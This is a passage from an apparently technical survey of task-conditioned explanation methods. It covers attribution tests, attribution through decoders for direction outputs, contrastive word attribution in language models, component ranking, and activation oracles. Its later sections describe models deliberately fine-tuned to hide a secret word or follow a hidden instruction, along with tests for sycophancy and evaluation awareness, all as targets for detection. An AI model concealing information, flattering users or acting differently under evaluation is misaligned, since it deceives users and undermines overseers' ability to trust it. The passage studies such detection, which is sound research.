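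A method that avoids the rank-one problem may still fail to depend on the class. *CASE* (2025) reports that many activation-based methods, the family that includes Grad-CAM, give nearly identical maps for different classes, although the matrix argument does not apply to them. But Grad-CAM separated cats from dogs fairly well in Stalder and colleagues' test. Since a method's performance can vary between settings, users need to test it on their own encoder and heads.

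### The wrong-condition test

The wrong-condition test keeps the input, the encoder and the explainer fixed and changes only the condition. Depending on the method, the condition may be a class index, TAGE's vector, a corpus of examples or the score where the backward pass starts. For two tasks A and B, the test has three steps:

1. Explain the same input once with A's condition and once with B's.
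2. Measure how similar the two explanations are, for instance by the rank correlation of their scores.
3. Delete the same number of parts according to each explanation, and record how far A's prediction falls each time.

The result of the third step is a difference in fidelity:

gap = Fidelity_A(explanation for A) − Fidelity_A(explanation for B)

The tester should then swap A and B, because one explanation may be better than the other for both tasks. This happened in the shop network, where the PGExplainer trained on buyers beat the sellers' own explainer. Xie and colleagues did not run the test on TAGE.

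If the explanations differ and the gap is large in both directions, the explainer uses its condition, and this improves the explanations. If they differ but the gap is near zero, the input may contain enough evidence for two equally good explanations, or the condition may only be adding noise.

If the explanations for two tasks are nearly the same, the explainer may be ignoring the condition, or the tasks may use the same evidence. To tell which, one can remove each part in turn on a sample of inputs and record how much each head's score falls. In the three-head example, the falls for A and B differ, so identical explanations would be wrong for at least one of them. A head that computed 5z₁ would have falls five times as large as A's, and its explanation should look just like A's. A realistic case is solubility and hERG toxicity, whose scores were closely related in Wu and colleagues' study.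 A method that marks important groups without a sign could reasonably mark many of the same groups for both.

The inputs should also contain evidence for both tasks, which most of Stalder and colleagues' cat and dog photographs probably did not.

With artificial data, the correct explanation can be known in advance. *ConEx* (2026) describes a test that uses this on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds built from separate parts. For each bird, the tester picks two classes that each share two parts with it, with no overlap between the pairs. An explanation gets half a point if the first class's parts gain importance when that class is the target, and another half if the second class's parts lose importance. Maps that are identical for both targets score 0, and random maps average about 0.5.

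This score counts only the direction of the change. In the three-layer example, the first input's share rises from 0.580 for the second head to 0.604 for the first, and the second input's share falls. Two nearly identical maps would therefore get the maximum score. The test should also report the size of the change or the gap in fidelity.

A similarity score needs a baseline. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, compared attribution methods on 1,000 photographs and found that the methods' maps for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of only 0.48, so a correlation of 0.5 between the maps for two tasks would be no lower than the average between two methods. They also warn that deleting pixels, like deleting edges from a graph, produces inputs unfamiliar to the model and makes fidelity-type scores unreliable. Part of this error should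 cancel when one explanation's score is subtracted from another's, but not if one map is compact and the other scattered.

### When the output is a direction or a rotation

So far the target has been one number, such as the score of a class. A network that estimates where a person is looking outputs a vector of three numbers, z, and a fixed decoder divides this vector by its length to give a direction, p = z/‖z‖. Ordinary attribution methods require a single number, so people often add the three together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution to choices that papers don't state, and the choice of this number is easy to leave out of a paper.

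*Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) shows that the sum can fail in two ways. Suppose the output is a two-dimensional direction, (0.71, 0.71), which is an angle of 45 degrees. One pixel raises both numbers by the same amount. It gets credit because the sum rises, but it only lengthens the vector, and the decoder discards the length. Another pixel lowers the first number and raises the second by the same amount. This turns the direction as efficiently as possible, but the pixel gets no credit because the sum doesn't change.

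If the network fixes the length of its output, the first failure disappears but the second remains. For vectors of length 1, the sum is greatest at 45 degrees, and a small turn near that maximum barely changes it. Choosing another smooth function of the output doesn't help, because it also has a maximum and a minimum over all directions, and therefore at least two such blind points.

The alternative keeps every way in which the direction can turn. For each pixel i, let Jᵢ be the vector of slopes of all the outputs with respect to that pixel. The tangent-based score is

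‖(I − ppᵀ)Jᵢ‖

where I − ppᵀ removes the part of Jᵢ that points along p and so changes only the length. In the example, the first pixel now scores zero and the second gets full credit. The method requires one backward pass for each output number. It also means that a single gradient vector can't describe such a head. An explainer like TAGE would need several condition vectors, one for each way the prediction can turn.

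Bin Zaqy and Bent point out that classifiers have a milder version of the first failure. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an explanation of a raw class score can credit a region that raises all scores equally, even though this doesn't affect the prediction. Subtracting the average over classes removes this credit.

In their synthetic test images, the left half determines a rotation and the right half affects only the length of the output vector. Separate parts of the network process the two halves, so any credit on the right half is an error. The network represents the rotation as a quaternion, a vector of four numbers whose length the decoder ignores. The sum of the four numbers has its blind points where all four are equal, which is a turn of 120 degrees about the diagonal axis.

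Of 2,000 test images, 52 fell in the bin closest to the blind points. In that bin, the sum placed only 0.495 of its credit on the correct half, no better than chance, while the tangent-based target stayed above 0.9997. In the bin furthest from the blind points, the sum reached about 0.96. The 52 images need not lie exactly at a blind point, so the 0.495 figure describes the surrounding region. Strict separation of the two halves is also an extreme case. In related tests on angles and gaze-like directions, where one network processed the whole image, the compared Grad-CAM targets differed by at most 0.007.

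On real photographs, Bin Zaqy and Bent deleted the highest-scoring pixels and measured how many degrees the prediction moved, with more movement being better. The rows for averages cover deletions of 10% to 90% of the pixels.

| Task | Sum of raw outputs | Sum of rotation-matrix entries | Tangent-based target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze, 10% deleted | 4.5 | – | 6.5 |
| Gaze, average | 8.0 | – | 9.1 |
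| Object pose from a quaternion, average | 47.8 | – | 56.6 |
| Object pose from six numbers, average | 48.9 | 49.2 | 63.0 |

The last row is the most informative. The entries of the rotation matrix depend only on the predicted rotation, so their sum ignores everything the decoder discards, but it did no better than the sum of raw outputs. This suggests that most of the gain comes from keeping all the directions of change. However, a ReLU removed negative values from the maps for the two sums but not from the tangent-based maps, so some of the 14-degree difference may come from the ReLU.

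The other rows have confounds too. The gaze results come from one person's photographs, which were also used to decide when to stop training, and the advantage disappeared once 70% of the pixels were removed. On one trained gaze network, covering patches of the image did better than the tangent-based map. For object pose, the gain was larger near the blind points, as the theory predicts, but those poses were also harder for the network. With LayerCAM in place of Grad-CAM, a modified tangent-based version and the plain sum performed about equally.

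In a third task, predicting the time of day from photographs of plants, the tangent-based target did better than the sum on two networks and worse on two. Six targets were then compared on 100 of the plant images. The two that depend only on the predicted time changed that prediction least, by about 1.65 hours, while a single raw output number changed it by 2.95 hours. Like the gradient of head D in the first section, a tangent-based map describes small changes at the current input, whereas deleting a tenth of an image is a large change.

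## Language models: the same activations under different questions

A language model uses the same output layer for translation, arithmetic, legal advice and every other task. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every token. The output layer turns the last activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next. Because tasks don't have their own output layers, the user has to construct a target for the explainer.

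### Why one word rather than another

An explanation can target the score of the predicted word, but like the raw class scores in the previous section, this score can rise without the word becoming more probable. The difference between two words' scores avoids this problem because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Explaining this difference shows why the model gives one word a higher probability than another. Yin and Neubig proposed such contrastive explanations of word predictions in 2022.

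Suppose a model continues "Right now the keys" with "are". We delete one word at a time and record how far each score falls (the numbers are invented).

| Word deleted | Fall in "are" | Fall in "is" | Fall in "were" | Fall in "are" minus "is" | Fall in "are" minus "were" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| now | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| keys | 3 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The plural "keys" and the word "now" both contribute to the model's score for "are". But the model scores "are" higher than "is" because of "keys", and higher than "were" because of "now". The input and the prediction are the same in both comparisons, and only the alternative differs.

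A contrast between two words is a linear head on the last activation, whose weights are one word's output weights minus the other's. Head C in the three-head example, z₁ − z₂, has this form, and COCOA's foil serves the same purpose using examples. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs, far too many for an explainer with one output per target. A gradient method needs only one backward pass for any pair the user picks.

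### Matryoshka attribution

An explanation of the model's parts, instead of the input's words, can also target the difference between two answers' scores. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks a model's internal components by how much they contribute to one answer's lead over another. These components can be attention heads, which move information between tokens and are unrelated to task heads, or the feed-forward blocks between them.

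The method, MAttr, learns one score per component from pairs of prompts with different correct answers. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores S into mask values α = sigmoid(S + c), choosing c so that the values add up to k.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, giving each component α times its normal output plus (1 − α) times its output on the second prompt.
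4. Adjust S to increase the lead of the first prompt's answer over the second's.

Scores of 2, 0 and −2 give the mask (0.71, 0.25, 0.04) with a budget of 1 and (0.96, 0.75, 0.29) with a budget of 2. The budget changes at every training step, so one run produces a ranking that works for subsets of any size.

MAttr is a task-specific explainer because it learns a separate set of scores for each task and shares nothing between tasks during training. Its explanations are coarse, since every prompt in a task gets the same scores. Arora and colleagues suggest training a network to output scores for a given task or prompt, which would be closer to TAGE, but they leave this to future work.

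Some of the learned scores do transfer between tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues ranked the components by one task's scores and tested the ranking on another task. The scores transferred well between subtraction, addition and a task about months, and all three sets of scores ranked the same two attention heads highly. The more closely two tasks' scores correlated, the better they transferred. This resembles the transfer between the fraud tasks in the shop network.

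The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests such rankings by keeping the top components and replacing the outputs of the rest with those from the other prompt. Its main score is the correct answer's remaining lead divided by its lead in the full model, averaged over subsets of different sizes. MAttr is first on the official leaderboard with a score of 5.6, and the runner-up has 1.95. In Arora and colleagues' own comparison, MAttr also beat every baseline they tested, including Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input (p < 0.05).

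A score of 1 would mean that the chosen components reproduce the full model's preference on average, so 5.6 means that they produce a preference several times as strong. MAttr trains to maximise the lead, and overshooting raises its benchmark score. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and add a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the correct answer still comes out ahead and gives more weight to small subsets. On compactness, MAttr was either ahead of Integrated Gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component. It overtook Integrated Gradients when training used small budgets more often, but its main score fell somewhat.

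Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, MAttr's scores are on average a form of Integrated Gradients. Further steps improve the scores, but MAttr has to be trained separately for each new task.

### The same facts under different queries

If one summary of the activations worked for every question, there would be no need to choose a target. *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) reports relevant measurements from GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts state two facts, such as that Lina is red and Niko is blue, and then ask about one of the two people.

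Shu switched one person's colour, kept the other's colour and the question fixed, and recorded how the activation at the question changed in a middle layer. He then measured the share of this change's squared length that each of two sets of 16 directions captured. One set came from the task itself. The other contained the leading principal components of the model's activations on ordinary text, which are the directions in which those activations vary most. The last column gives the share that 16 random directions would capture on average.

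| Model | Numbers per activation | Task directions | Principal components | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 69.9% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1,536 | 66.8% | 14.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2,048 | 63.5% | 6.1% | 0.8% |

As expected, directions fitted to a task capture more of it than general ones, but the gap is large. A summary that kept only the principal components would lose 84% to 94% of the movement caused by changing a fact. TACENR's variance weights and the variance rule for merging maps also favour whatever varies most, so they could have the same problem. However, the table measures movement in the activation, and some of the lost movement may not affect the answer.

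The next question is whether the activation changes with the query. For two colours coded as a = ±1 and b = ±1, Shu writes the activation as

h = μ + aA + bB + abI

where μ is the average activation, A and B are the effects of each person's colour, and I is their interaction. The product ab is 1 when the colours match and −1 when they differ, so I represents whether they match. In the middle layers, I accounted for 49% of the combined squared length of A, B and I in GPT-2, 82% in Qwen2.5 and 65% in Llama 3.2.

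In a related set of prompts, Shu split the interaction into a part that stays the same when the question is about a different person and a part that reverses. The constant part made up 94%, 87% and 82% of the total in the three models. When the prompts gave both colours and shapes, the interaction between colours was about as strong for questions about shapes as for questions about colours. The models evidently keep relations that aren't needed to answer the current question.

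Later layers make the answer depend on the question by responding differently to the same content. Shu changed Qwen2.5's middle activations along one fixed direction that represents the relation, and measured the lead of the correct answer when the two people's colours differ. This lead rose by 0.0030 in prompts with the answers "orange" and "purple", but fell by 0.0022 in prompts built around a word mapping, with the answers "red" and "blue". In the notation of the first section, the change in the activation was the same but g, the gradient of the target, differed. Therefore, even with a complete description of the activation, we would not know whether a feature raises or lowers the lead.

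These effects are tiny. The prompts and the answer words changed together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the reversal. In Llama 3.2, both effects were positive. The models are small, and the sentences are short templates.

### A question as the condition

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) lets the user ask about a model's activations in plain language. It fine-tunes a second language model, the decoder, on activations paired with questions and answers. In the training data, the model under study is told to adopt some trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the decoder has to answer questions about that model's behaviour, such as what tone it takes.

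During training, the decoder could learn merely to copy the instruction out of the activations. Perhaps partly for this reason, researchers sometimes take activations only from the user's message, or from the message and the reply, and not from the instruction's own tokens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists generalisation beyond the training data as one of the method's difficulties.

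Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train such decoders on a wider mix of data. The prompt for an activation oracle contains a layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, each activation v is added to the oracle's own activation h at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

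For h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 10), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The oracle's later layers can then combine the activations with the words of the question, and the oracle writes an answer. Rescaling lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, but it discards their length. A single activation v and its double, 2v, produce the same h′, so an oracle couldn't report the score of head A, which depends on length.

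The training set has about a million examples. It combines Pan and colleagues' questions with yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the oracle predicts the tokens just before or after the activations. An oracle that ignored the question would do badly on this mix, because the prompts require very different kinds of answer.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. In one test, the model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another, the model followed a hidden instruction, and the oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. The oracles matched or beat the earlier internal methods in all four tests, and the best method of any kind in three.

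### What a question leaves open

TAGE's condition vector comes from a head, so it specifies an output, whereas a question specifies a property that may be unrelated to the output. In Shu's prompts, an oracle might correctly report that Lina and Niko have different colours while the model is answering a question about shapes. The report would be true of the activation but would not explain the model's answer. Finding out whether the property affects the output would require changing the activation and checking whether the output changes, as Shu did. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles don't reveal the mechanism behind an answer.

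In return, the user can ask about a property that has no head, without any new training. But the question also gives the decoder a lot of information. If it asks for a country's currency, the decoder can guess "dollar" or "euro" without using the activations.

The wrong-condition test doesn't catch this, because any language model gives different answers to different questions. These decoders need a test that keeps the question fixed and changes or removes the activations.

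### Reading the text instead of the model

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compares a decoder trained by Pan and colleagues' method with a model that receives the original text and the question but no activations. The factual questions come from earlier tests of such decoders and cover topics such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama 3.1 8B, both scored 0.64 on average. With Ministral 8B, the model without activations scored 0.68 and the decoder 0.61.

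Li and colleagues trained these decoders themselves. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and model, so results may depend on the implementation.

The decoder never receives the text, so it must get some information from the activations. Li and colleagues suspected that it recovers the text and then answers from its own knowledge, a shortcut called text inversion. To see whether this was possible, they trained another model to reconstruct the input from one layer's activations, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of question, the same as the decoder, so text inversion could account for the decoder's entire score.

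Swapping in activations from a different text wouldn't rule this out, because a decoder that reads the text would change its answer too. A better test is to ask the decoder for something the target model has learned but the text doesn't contain. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on biographies of invented people, then gave it prompts that contained a person's name but none of the facts in question. The table shows how often the decoder gave the correct attribute.

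| Attributes in the biographies | Country | Food | Music | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the person's name | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled between people | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The decoder does well only when the answer can be guessed from the name. On the shuffled biographies, its answers agreed more with the original attributes than with the shuffled ones the target model had learned.

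This failure may be partly because the activations barely contain the facts in question, in which case even a perfect decoder couldn't report them. In a related experiment, a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to the activations to predict one attribute) was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

Li and colleagues also reversed the set-up, training the decoder on invented facts that the target model had never seen. They argue that a faithful decoder should then score 0, but theirs scored between 0.12 and 0.45. Comparing these scores with 0 slightly overstates the problem, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a decoder that had learned the list could guess about a tenth of the answers correctly. The score of 0.12 for countries is close to that level, but the 0.45 for foods is far above it, which suggests that the decoder was using facts learned in its own training.

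Activation oracles do better on shuffled biographies. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with oracles that had never trained on the invented people. For the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training mix, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. The open-weight models answered over 80% of direct questions correctly, so the oracles missed most of what the models had learned. But neither the text nor the oracles' training contained these facts, so the gain is good evidence that the oracles read information from the activations.

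*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an even tighter control for models with secret words. Each model processes the same request for a hint, followed by the same neutral reply. Because the text is identical for every secret, an oracle can tell the secrets apart only from the activations.

### Fixed answers, better questions and repeated samples

A decoder can also be biased towards one answer. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles built on Qwen models often answered "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as chance. But its score for "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for a random sycophantic case than for a random normal case 83% of the time. The activations influenced the oracle, but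 not enough to overcome its preference for "No".

The order of the options can also matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, presents the options in both orders, and averages the score differences. Averaging cancels out any constant bias the oracle has toward the second option.

To discourage text inversion during training, Bauer and colleagues had a language model split a written chain of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations on it. On their benchmark, AObench, replacing Pan and colleagues' questions with these raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes to the training raised it to 0.435. Like Dabkowski and Gal's false labels,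 these questions add training examples on which the shortcut fails.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) first trains a decoder to reconstruct the original text. The question is always "What does this representation encode?", so this stage does not train the decoder to use the question.

Oracles also produce made-up details. Bauer and colleagues reduce this by sampling ten answers and keeping one only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word test, this filter raised accuracy from 46.6% for single answers to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed. The filter can't detect a fixed bias, because an oracle that always answers "No" would pass every time.

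Some evidence suggests that oracles can add to what can be learned from the text. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with the activations of the last 50 tokens, higher than Qwen3-8B scored when asked the same question with the full text. With only the last activation, however, the oracle scored 1.26.

A specialized tool such as a linear probe may still be the better choice for a single well-defined property. Bauer and colleagues gave their oracles extra training on a set of narrow tasks, but the oracles consistently failed to beat linear probes. The researchers recommend oracles for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model backtracked.
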